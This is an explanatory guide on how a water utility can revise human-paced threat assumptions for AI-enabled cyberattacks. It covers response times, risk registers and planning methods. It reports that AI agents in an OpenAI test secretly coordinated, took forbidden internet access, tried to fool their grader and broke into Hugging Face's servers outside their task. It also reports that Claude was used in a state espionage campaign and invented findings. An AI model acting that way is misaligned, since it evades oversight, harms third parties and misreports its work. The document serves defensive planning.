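People are unlikely to respond within an hour at two in the morning on a holiday. A one-hour response therefore probably means that software disconnects the control network without human approval, and a broken sensor will sometimes trigger it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software disconnects the network by mistake six times a year, and each mistake costs $20,000 in overtime and disruption, for a total of $120,000 a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1% a year, the utility can expect about 600 needless disconnections for every attack. The operators would probably have switched the system off long before the attack came.

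The utility could install a second detector at each stage and disconnect the network only if both raise an alarm. False alarms would become much rarer if the two detectors rarely made the same mistake. But if each has a 0.3 chance of detecting the attack and they work independently, the chance that both detect it is only 0.09. Over three stages, P_I falls from 0.66 to 1 − 0.91³, or about 0.25.

The rule has other dangers besides cost. Attackers who learn it could set off the alarm to make the utility interrupt its own supply. Disconnecting the network quickly is also useful only if the plant can run or stop safely until the crew arrives to operate it by hand.

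A more promising arrangement is to let the software take minor, reversible steps by itself, such as closing remote connections or blocking changes to the plant's settings, while the operator still decides whether to disconnect everything. A contractor might then lose an hour's work to a false alarm, but the town would keep its water. During a real attack, the block may give the operator time to think. Schwartau recommends that managers agree beforehand which reaction follows which alarm, because he had seen companies almost come to a halt during an attack for lack of such a policy.

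### How fast are real intrusions?

Some of the best recent figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations of breaches during 2025. Mandiant sells security services, so its advice deserves some caution, but these figures come from intrusions it investigated, not from a product test.

Some criminals break into a network and pass their access to another group, which may then demand a ransom. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work at once.

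The 22-second figure covers only one step of an attack, the hand-off from one group to another. In a separate summary, Mandiant says more cautiously that the hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds, and links this to groups that work together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. If the eight-hour stage in the invented case shrank to 22 seconds and nothing else changed, P_I would still be 0.66, since 38 hours would remain after it. The faster hand-off matters far more to an office that leaves minor malware alerts until the next morning. In 2022, its staff might have cleaned up the infection before the second group arrived. Kutscher now advises treating routine malware alerts as high priority.

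AI also seems to have contributed little to this acceleration. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and says that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and system failures. Human criminals got faster by organising themselves better. A planner who takes "human speed" from an old report may therefore underestimate the speed of human attackers as well as that of software.

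Other intruders move more slowly. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases. These medians measure how long defenders took to detect the attackers, not how long the attackers needed. They suggest that many organisations would gain little by cutting their response time from six hours to one, because they wouldn't detect the attack for days.

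### Human timings hidden in a plan

Plans rarely state that attackers work at human speed. The assumption is usually hidden in ordinary arrangements, where nobody thinks to review it.

Staffed hours are the easiest to find. An office that closes at five on Friday and opens at nine on Monday is empty for 64 hours, which is also the longest delay Schwartau gives for notifying someone of an attack. The 48-hour attack in the invented case would fit into that weekend at its original speed.

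Routine checks are less likely to catch attackers who work faster than humans. If an operator inspects the system every eight hours, there is a 25% chance that an inspection falls within a stage that lasts two hours. If the attackers finish the same stage in 12 minutes, the chance is 2.5%. Speed therefore reduces both the probability of detection and the time left afterwards. The earlier calculation ignored the effect on probability by keeping it at 0.3 throughout.

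Escalation calls add delays that never appear in a technical plan, and the utility's own exercise found that they added an hour and 40 minutes. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents that breached Hugging Face gained administrator control of several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI says one of its teams had already seen agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know that the board existed. The attack ended on 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI connected it with its own agents a week later, according to Willison's timeline.

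Patch windows, the periods that organisations allow for installing security fixes, rest on a similar assumption. A rule that staff must install fixes within 30 days works only if attackers need longer than that to exploit the flaw. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 the average exploitation came seven days before the fix was available. No deadline protects against attackers who act that early, though installing the fix still stops later ones. Until a fix exists, the utility needs another defence, such as keeping the vulnerable equipment off any network that outsiders can reach.

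A few unstated assumptions about timing fail against slow attackers. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, which works only if someone notices an intrusion within that time. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days, by which point a 90-day log would hold no record of how they got in. The utility would have the same problem in its scenario of slowly drifting instruments.

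Mutual aid, the help that neighbouring organisations have promised each other, also takes time to arrive. It can work if the defences hold until then. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) modelled sabotage attacks on small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear plant. Keeping the attackers from their target until an off-site force arrived succeeded 78% of the time against six or fewer attackers who struck in sequence.

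Neighbouring utilities have promised to send tankers, which might take 24 hours to arrive. In the invented case, at the attackers' original speed, the tankers would arrive before the supply became unsafe if the attack was detected after either of the first two stages. If the attackers worked three times as fast, the tankers would always arrive too late, even though the crew would still have a 0.51 chance of interrupting the attack. The staff therefore need a separate response time for each kind of help. For the tankers, they could start by phoning a neighbouring utility on a Saturday night and asking how soon a driver could leave.

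## Which assumptions fail against an automated attacker, and which still hold?

The water utility's plan assumes a human attacker in more than its working hours and patch windows. The staff judged the group's strength by its three members, assumed those members would get tired or frightened, and expected every failed attempt to set the group back. These assumptions make up a human-paced attacker model, which bases its timings, staffing and costs on what human operators can do. Two well-documented cases, a spying campaign that people supervised and a break-in that nobody ordered, show which of these assumptions fail against an automated attacker.

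### The spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

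Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while its operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

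The AI overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several outside experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's independence. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls the operation "a hybrid model" under human direction and doubts the 90% figure. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Other researchers said at the time that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. Mythos Preview did so the following April, when it completed a 32-step simulated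 attack by itself. The 90% figure is harder to check because Anthropic holds the records.

The AI's share of the work matters a good deal when estimating an attacker's strength, although most of the experts Live Science consulted thought it hardly mattered whether that share was 50% or 90%. If people do half the work, three attackers can achieve as much as six could without AI. If people do a tenth of it, three can achieve as much as thirty, provided that they can pay for the computing and the AI's work is good enough to use.

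Later cases suggest that other attackers now work the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Individual operators handled dozens of victims at once, and some breaches took two or three hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned what they stole into money. Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so they show what some attackers can do rather than what most achieve.

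### The break-in at Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents and no human attacker. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of these tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs an incident in which some agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of their joint work aimed to fool the program that they expected to mark their answers. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that program worked.

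The attack developed quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 more. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and at about 04:40 the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. By about 16:00 that day, another agent could run its own code on the servers.

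This was not misuse. OpenAI paid to run the agents and had switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked many of their actions. The incident is therefore good evidence of how quickly and widely a large group of agents can act, but poor evidence of what a malicious group would plan or could afford.

The account has limits too. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say they note wherever it removed anything important to their conclusions. They also relied on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and caught some of the agents making mistakes.

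### What to record instead of human limits

The water utility's staff can go through their human-paced model and replace each assumption with something that would limit software.

| Assumption about human attackers | What to record for an automated attacker |
|---|---|
| More people can do more work | Number of agents, and the share of work that people still do |
| Experts are scarce | Quality of the model, with knowledge of the site as a separate entry |
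| Attention is limited | Minutes of human review for each hour of AI work |
| People get tired | Hours of computing that the attackers can buy or steal |
| Failed attempts are expensive | Price of an attempt, and the chance that it alerts the defenders |
| Large groups are hard to coordinate | How agents share findings, and which services they all depend on |
| Attackers fear punishment | How much the operators fear it, and whether the model still refuses requests |
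| Attackers' aims are stable | The instructions given, and how far the agents might stray from them |

**Headcount.** The number of agents an attacker can run depends largely on the budget and the price of the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with a leading closed model would cost $85. At that price, 700 attempts would cost about $60,000, or twenty times the water group's $3,000. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 each, they would cost about $830. The group could therefore afford a swarm of agents, but they would run on a weaker model than the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

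The budget isn't a firm limit either. Anthropic describes a lone hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 in a month-long campaign run entirely on AI access keys stolen from other customers. The staff should therefore enter computing power separately from money.

**Expertise.** Another group in the same report targeted about fifty organisations, and Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates. One of the group's automated research projects produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The students were not complete novices, since one had interned at a security company. But the case supports a wider finding from Anthropic, whose study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity casts doubt on using technical sophistication to judge how dangerous an attacker is. Lack of skill is now a weak reason to drop a group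 from a threat assessment, though lack of knowledge about a particular plant is still a stronger one.

**Attention.** Suppose an intrusion takes four hours of AI work and ten minutes of a person's time, the upper figures in the first GTG-1002 example. One person could then supervise 24 intrusions at once, or only six if checking the AI's work for invented results raised the ten minutes to forty. The need for supervision hardly protects a single water plant from three people, but it could limit an attack on hundreds of plants.

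**Fatigue.** The student group's research continued while its owners were away, and a holiday weekend would not interrupt it. Agents can still stop suddenly. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time, and by early morning all eleven of the most important coordinators had gone. The investigators never learned why. An attacker who depends on one source of computing could lose all its agents just as suddenly.

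**Failed attempts.** When a security company detects a spy's software, the spy normally has to spend time and money replacing it. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to rebuild its software each time a security product detected it. At Hugging Face, some agents accepted failure in their own tasks to gather information for the others. But failure could still deter them. After one agent's experiment permanently ended its run, others warned the group not to repeat it.

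**Coordination.** A planner shouldn't treat 1,200 agents as equivalent to 1,200 employees. The agents soon developed mailboxes, rules about who owned a piece of work, and signatures to prove who had written a message. But they also overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By the end of the study period, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the marking program.

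**Punishment.** Nobody can imprison an AI agent, but the person who launches it still risks arrest. AI probably weakens deterrence most by reducing the number of people a plot needs, since each of them might talk, get caught or have second thoughts. Large programmes used to manage this risk by hiding their purpose from their own staff. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. GTG-1002 likewise hid the full purpose of its work from Claude.

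A human accomplice might refuse to help with an attack out of conscience, and a model's refusals can partly replace that safeguard. At Hugging Face, at least one agent judged the attack malicious and didn't take part. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, so the utility shouldn't rely on refusals.

**Intent.** The Hugging Face agents began with a software test and ended up inside another company's servers. If the water group tells its agents to get into one plant, the agents might attack the plant's software supplier or a neighbouring utility on the way. The staff can write down the instruction they expect the attackers to give, then list the other systems agents might attack to carry it out. They should also ask what would happen if police arrested the group halfway through. Anthropic found scheduled programs that renewed stolen access without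 human involvement, and programs like these could keep running until the computing or the credentials ran out.

### Five attempts and two hundred

Suppose each attempt to get into the plant's control network has a 2% chance of success. A human group that has time for five independent attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10,

or 10%. Agents that make 200 independent attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

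1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98,

or 98%. The attackers are no more skilful in the second case, but success is now almost certain.

That result is probably too pessimistic for the utility, because 200 copies of one model attacking the same defence are not independent. The copies have the same training, so they are likely to try similar things and miss the same opportunities. A 2% average can hide this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is able to get past this particular defence, in which case each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. There is a 90% chance that it isn't able to, and then every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts becomes

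0.1 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Attempts | If independent | If all the copies share the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% |

After about twenty attempts, more copies add almost nothing to the chance of success. The actual chance for 200 attempts could be anywhere between 10% and 98%, or below 10% if failures alert the defenders.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a mistaken belief about how their work would be marked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, and they could have received full marks by handing in those answers. But they had read the test's published description and expected the marking program to check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never installed. About 95% of the agents in the attack were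 copies of one model, and a more varied group might have tested that belief sooner.

Sharing has the opposite effect once an attack works. After one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files, another confirmed it and hundreds joined in within hours. Anthropic describes a criminal who used agents in the same way, finding one successful approach and repeating it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. Compared with independent attackers, copies of one model may be less likely to get a first success but quicker to follow it with many more. This is particularly dangerous for utilities that run the same software.

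Attackers can also improve their chances by using several different models. If three unrelated models each have a 10% chance of being able to beat the defence, the chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Patient attackers can also wait for new models. Six releases during the utility's 18-month plan would raise the chance to about 47% if each had an independent 10% chance, although successive models from one developer probably share some weaknesses.

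For the same reason, if the utility can pay for 200 attempts on a copy of its network, it will probably learn more from 20 attempts with each of ten models than from 200 with one.

### What stays slow

Some parts of an attack depend on objects, places and other people. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. They could get advice almost immediately, but another test would presumably require another rocket.

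In biology, too, writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. A customer of an illicit reseller used Claude to write a full grant application for virus research in about an hour. The proposed work required live viruses and a high-containment laboratory, which Claude could not supply. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. In the laboratory trial, few novices finished the core tasks, even though the researchers supplied the equipment and materials.

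A rough comparison shows where the two kinds of attack differ.

| Stage | Cyberattack on the water plant | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | AI can do much of it in hours | AI can shorten it considerably |
| Getting what the attack needs | Mostly software and computing, sometimes within hours | Physical materials and equipment, which suppliers may refuse to sell |
| Making it work | Agents can practise day and night on common software, but not easily on this plant's equipment | People have to do practical work, and a failure can cost weeks |
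| Reaching the target | Through a network, from anywhere | Somebody has to transport and release the material |
| Harm | Hours later, once the water reaches customers | Days or weeks later, as people fall ill |
| Who might notice first | The AI provider or the plant's operators | The AI provider, suppliers, colleagues or health services |

Some invented timings show how much this matters. If AI makes the first three stages of the earlier 48-hour water attack ten times as fast but cannot make the water flow faster through the pipes, the total falls to 17.4 hours. In a second invented example, a biological attack takes 4 weeks of planning, 8 to get materials, 24 of laboratory work and 4 to prepare and carry out the release. Planning ten times as fast cuts the total only from 40 weeks to 36.4. If better advice also halved the laboratory work, the total would be 24.4 weeks.

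The biological attack still gives defenders far more time and outsiders more chances to notice it. But AI could make such an attack more likely to work without making it much faster, and could lead more people to try. The harm could also be much greater, since a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attackers have finished. People planning defenses against biological attacks should therefore worry less about shorter warning times and more about how many groups could complete the slow stages.

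Unfamiliar industrial equipment is a less dependable obstacle. The water group would struggle to practise on controls it has never seen, but a model has already completed AISI's simulated industrial network. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic reports only the claim. The utility can still assume that its equipment would slow the attackers down, but it should recheck this assumption more often than those about pipes and tanks.

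Thieves have to sell data or negotiate a ransom and move the money, which slows them down. That does little to protect the utility from people who only want to cause damage.

Limits on accounts help for a while. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days. In another case, criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks. The staff had assumed that each ban would delay the group by three days. That seems reasonable for an organised group with replacement accounts, but perhaps too short for three amateurs. Account limits don't help if the attackers run the model on their own machines.

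### Do defenders get the same speed?

Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages. They know their own systems, can test them without hiding, and can change them when they find a flaw. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amounts of data from the GTG-1002 investigation. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

Defenders can also exploit the access that agents in a swarm share. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active and had the cloud provider Modal close off a compromised machine the agents had been using. Some agents took the failure for an ordinary outage and waited for the service to recover. The lockout shows how one action can stop many agents that depend on the same access, although it did not defeat the attack at its height, since most of the other agents had already stopped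 by then.

Faster analysis doesn't make a whole organisation faster. Even with Claude's help, Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign, in which individual steps had taken hours. Wijk and colleagues needed six days at OpenAI for their analysis, and about $400,000 worth of computing, which they received free. OpenAI also had to give them a version of its model without cyber safeguards, because they had interfered with the work. A water utility could not count on getting similar help.

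Patching is a clearer example of the problem. Suppose a flaw in the plant's software becomes public, and attackers need 20 days to build a working attack. The utility needs 15 days to work out whether the flaw affects it and to prepare and test a fix. It then waits 10 days for approval and another 15 until it can safely stop the equipment to install the fix. The plant is exposed for 20 days, from day 20 to day 40.

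| Case | Attack ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | Day 20 | Day 40 | 20 |
| AI makes both sides' technical work ten times as fast | Day 2 | Day 26.5 | 24.5 |
| The same, with approval in 1 day and a stoppage within 3 | Day 2 | Day 5.5 | 3.5 |

In the second case, both sides get the same improvement from AI, yet the plant is exposed for longer because almost all of the attackers' work was technical, while the utility spent most of its time waiting. The third case depends on management and spare equipment, and little on AI.

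Defenders would do better if they found the flaw first and fixed it before anyone else knew. AI makes this more likely, which is the best argument that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers. But publishing the fix may show attackers where to look before the utility has installed it.

Mistakes also do more harm on the defenders' side. When Claude invented credentials for GTG-1002, the operators lost some time, but a false report of an intruder could leave the town without water. The utility therefore keeps a person in charge of drastic actions, which makes quick decisions important. The GTG-1002 attackers' review and approval took two to ten minutes, far less time than the utility's duty operator spent trying to reach a manager.

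## How are assumptions recorded, revised and assigned to someone?

The water utility's assumptions are now spread across a threat assessment, several drill reports and a few people's memories. If the head of IT security resigned, the others might not remember why the plan gives the attackers six hours. The staff need a single list of assumptions, and they need to know which ones could make the plan fail if they are wrong.

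### Which assumptions does the plan depend on?

RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends into a likely future, which became much harder to defend when the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting from an existing plan and examining what it takes for granted. Their method has five steps:

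1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan.
2. Ask which of them could fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening.
4. Prepare shaping actions, which influence whether an assumption holds.
5. Prepare hedging actions, which make its failure less damaging.

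Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the assumptions from the first step "load-bearing". Suppose the utility has paid to train its crew, who can now take manual control in five hours instead of nine. With another half an hour to notice the problem and call the crew, the plan takes five and a half hours, and the attackers need six. Attackers who were only 9% faster would catch up (6 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.09), so the six-hour assumption is load-bearing. The attackers' budget matters less. With $6,000 instead of $3,000, they could make more attempts, but the crew would have the same job to do in the same time.

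The six-hour assumption is also vulnerable, because a better model could overturn it within the plan's 18 months. Dewar expects the worst surprises from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, so the staff start there. They could hold treated water in a tank for longer, a shaping action that helps keep the assumption true. To find hedging actions, they imagine that the assumption has already failed and unsafe water has reached people's kitchens. They would then want a warning ready to send and bottled water set aside for the hospital.

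Shaping can also mean making an assumption fail on purpose. The staff never wanted the crew to need nine hours, and because of the training, the crew no longer did.

Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar suggests showing an outsider the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the outsider to add one. Plans also create new assumptions. When the managers signed a page letting the duty operator act alone, they began to assume that one tired person would use that authority at two in the morning. Other assumptions were once explicit, but people stopped noticing them as they became routine.

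The evidence that the method works is thin and comes from its developers. Dewar recalls a manufacturer whose plans, in late 2000, assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised when the analysts pointed this out, and the market declined before the company had finished considering a downturn. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and that a fair test over time would require running a competing plan in parallel. They settle for asking whether planners find the method useful. The method also gives no probabilities, so the utility can't use it to work out how much to spend.

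### A register for the water utility

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI safety assessment may become invalid when an assumption about a model's behaviour or safeguards fails. Developers often don't document these assumptions, so outsiders can't tell what the assessment covers.

The register below is for the attack on the water utility. Its values are invented, except for the four-month lag, which comes from published estimates. None of the figures come from a real utility, including the large water district that Dewar lists among the method's users.

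| Assumption | Value | Basis | Confidence | Review trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: general skill | One broadly capable security professional (OC2) | Older tests, plus the rule of adding one tier | Low | A downloadable model completes a simulated attack on industrial equipment | Head of IT security |
| Capability: knowledge of the plant | Public documents only | No known leak | Medium | A lost laptop, a leaked plan or a dispute with a contractor | Plant manager |
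| Resources | Three people and $3,000 | Threat assessment | Medium | Police report new members or money | Security manager |
| Access | The best open-weight model, without safeguards, four months behind closed models | Published estimates of the lag | Medium | The lag shrinks, or someone steals a leading model's weights | Head of IT security |
| Speed | Six hours from the first odd reading to unsafe water | Staff judgement | Low | Someone demonstrates this part of an attack in under 12 hours on similar equipment | Control engineer |
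| Warning | None before the first odd reading; the operator then calls the crew within 30 minutes | One exercise | Low | A late call in a drill, or a new alarm system | Operations manager |
| Response | Manual control five hours after the call | Two drills since the training | Medium | A slower drill, or a change in staffing | Operations manager |
| Outside help | Tankers after 24 hours; government technicians after 48 | A neighbour's promise; staff judgement | Low | The neighbour adopts the same control software | Emergency planner |

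The trigger for speed follows from the staff's earlier rule of assuming an attack twice as fast as the fastest one demonstrated. The six-hour assumption satisfies that rule only while the fastest demonstrated attack takes at least 12 hours.

The rows also affect one another. If the group gets a better model, the access row changes, and the owners of the skill and speed rows have to review theirs the same week. A leaked site plan would matter to the control engineer as well as the plant manager, because attackers who know the plant may need less time.

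"Six hours" is a judgement and looks more precise than it is. Where there is little historical data, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for likelihood and severity. The utility could similarly write "two to twelve hours, planning value six".

Each row has one owner, because members of a committee can easily assume that somebody else is watching it. The operations manager owns the crew's response time but would be embarrassed by a slow drill, so someone from outside the department should time the drills. The staff could also give each value an expiry date and a more pessimistic fallback value. For example, if the control engineer hasn't confirmed the six-hour figure by the end of March, the plan has to work with three hours until somebody does.

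### Triggers that go off in time

Dewar and colleagues want signposts that are unambiguous and that nobody has faked to mislead the planners. "AI becomes much more capable" is too ambiguous, since two managers could disagree about whether it has happened. A security vendor's announcement may be deliberately misleading, so the staff might wait until an independent tester confirms it.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act, and the one in the first row of the register probably doesn't. It goes off only once attackers can download a model that completes a simulated industrial attack. A closed model completed one much earlier. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview had finished AISI's industrial simulation. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, one could have matched it between September and December that year.

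A trigger tied to closed models would therefore have given the utility at least four months to prepare. That is enough time to retrain a crew, if training takes two months, but not to install new control equipment, which takes 18 months.

### How often should the staff review the register?

The IAEA suggests reviewing a national threat assessment and the design basis threats that come from it regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months. Its reasons for reviewing them sooner include an event anywhere that significantly changes the threat, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear material; a change in the law or in who is responsible for responding; a change at the site; and a request from an operator. The water utility could give every employee the same right to request a review.

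In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The heads of six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed the statement.

The Five Eyes warning contains no measurements, and Satter (2026), in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, observed that it was light on detail and mostly repeated standard advice. But one signatory, the US cyber defence agency CISA, had already changed a timing assumption of its own. Satter reports that earlier that month CISA cut the time federal officials have to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, and gave AI as the reason.

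AISI's tests offer a way to put a number on "months". The institute estimates how long a cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a leading model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend continues, the length grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/4.7),

which is about 5.9 over 12 months and 14.2 over 18. At the IAEA's suggested interval, then, a model might be able to complete tasks 6 to 14 times as long by the time anyone reviewed the assumption. A 16-minute limit, which is AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would become a limit of between one and a half and four hours.

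The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a slower estimate from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which counts tasks that models complete half the time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
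| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 8.9 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14 times |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out the model that most slows the trend | 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 21 times |

AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 in about three months, so the rate of growth is an assumption that needs an owner. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models also succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, only six of which were eight hours or more, so the tests could hardly measure how capable the models were.

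The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure the damage it could do. A model that can complete tasks 14 times as long won't make 14 times as many people ill or cut the attack on the water plant from six hours to 26 minutes. AISI's tasks are self-contained puzzles, and the institute says its results don't show how models would do against defended, real-world systems. The growth figures are a reason to check the register more often, but the staff still need evidence about their own plant before they change a value.

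The owners could check the skill, access and speed rows every three months, a period in which AISI's February trend implies about 1.6-fold growth. The tankers and the plant's pipes change slowly enough for a yearly check. At each quarterly check, the owners ask whether a trigger has gone off and whether newer evidence has replaced the basis for a value. If neither has happened, they record the date and stop.

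One reasonable objection to frequent reviews is that staff may start reacting to headlines. A utility can't redesign its control room each time a company releases a model. The IAEA points out that a review needn't lead to a revision, and staff can require a stronger reason to change the plan than to review it.

For threats too urgent for a full review, the IAEA suggests agreeing on raised alert levels in advance, each with its own extra measures. On a raised alert, the utility might close its remote connections and put a second operator on the night shift. It can do both within hours, then undo them if the report that caused the alert turns out to be wrong.

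### Who is responsible for stronger attackers?

Some attackers will be too strong to include in the register because the utility could not afford to defend against them. They fall above the IAEA's capability limit, which the state sets and above which it has the main responsibility. The state has to include these attackers in its contingency plan and coordinate that plan with the operator's. The operator may still have to help protect the site or limit the harm.

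The limit depends on what attackers can do, and AI may push many more attackers over it. A government might have set its limit when only a few foreign states were above it. If a model then gives dozens of small groups similar abilities, the government becomes responsible for all of them without having hired anyone to deal with them. It could raise the limit and help operators pay for stronger defences, or expand its own response. If it does neither, the utility and the government may each expect the other to handle the same attack.

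The American plan for severe cyberattacks shows how much would be left to the utility. *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a November report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος based on *Newsweek* interviews, described US preparations for a "black" attack, the highest of six levels. An attack at that level poses an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives. The preparations come from the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 and a draft update that CISA published in December 2024, so they are older than the headlines made them seem.

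Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan* reports that the draft plan divides incident response four ways. CISA leads technical help for the victim, the Justice Department and the FBI investigate, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The victim manages the effects on its own operations, typically without federal involvement if it is a private company. A privately owned water utility should therefore not expect a federal agency to run its plant by hand, even during a "black" attack.

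Help may also take time to become useful. According to 2022 CISA guidance mentioned in the Greek report, the first two days after an attack could bring confusion and communication failures. This is a reason to keep the 48 hours in the register's last row, though the guidance doesn't show that help will arrive by then.

The American scale ranks an incident by its consequences, while the IAEA's limit is based on the attacker's capability, and the two don't always match. Three amateurs with a good model might cause a "black" incident, while a foreign intelligence service might only read a few emails. During an attack, the utility can usually see the consequences long before anyone knows who is responsible, as the South Korean police found with the bank attacks. It therefore makes more sense to agree that the utility will call for government help when, say, it expects to be unable to supply safe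 water for more than 12 hours, whoever the attacker is.

AI developers are operators too, because they have to protect their models from theft and misuse. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, covers part of this work. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, signatories agree to write scenarios for each such risk they identify and to set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their security should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, along with any others the developer expects. Signatories must also assign responsibility for the risks within the company and reassess their safety framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

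These duties resemble a register, but the developer decides the strongest attacker to plan for, whereas the state decides this in the IAEA's system. A developer that decides it can't stop a top-priority operation by a foreign state may well be right, but only a government can then provide the missing defense, so the government needs to know about the decision.

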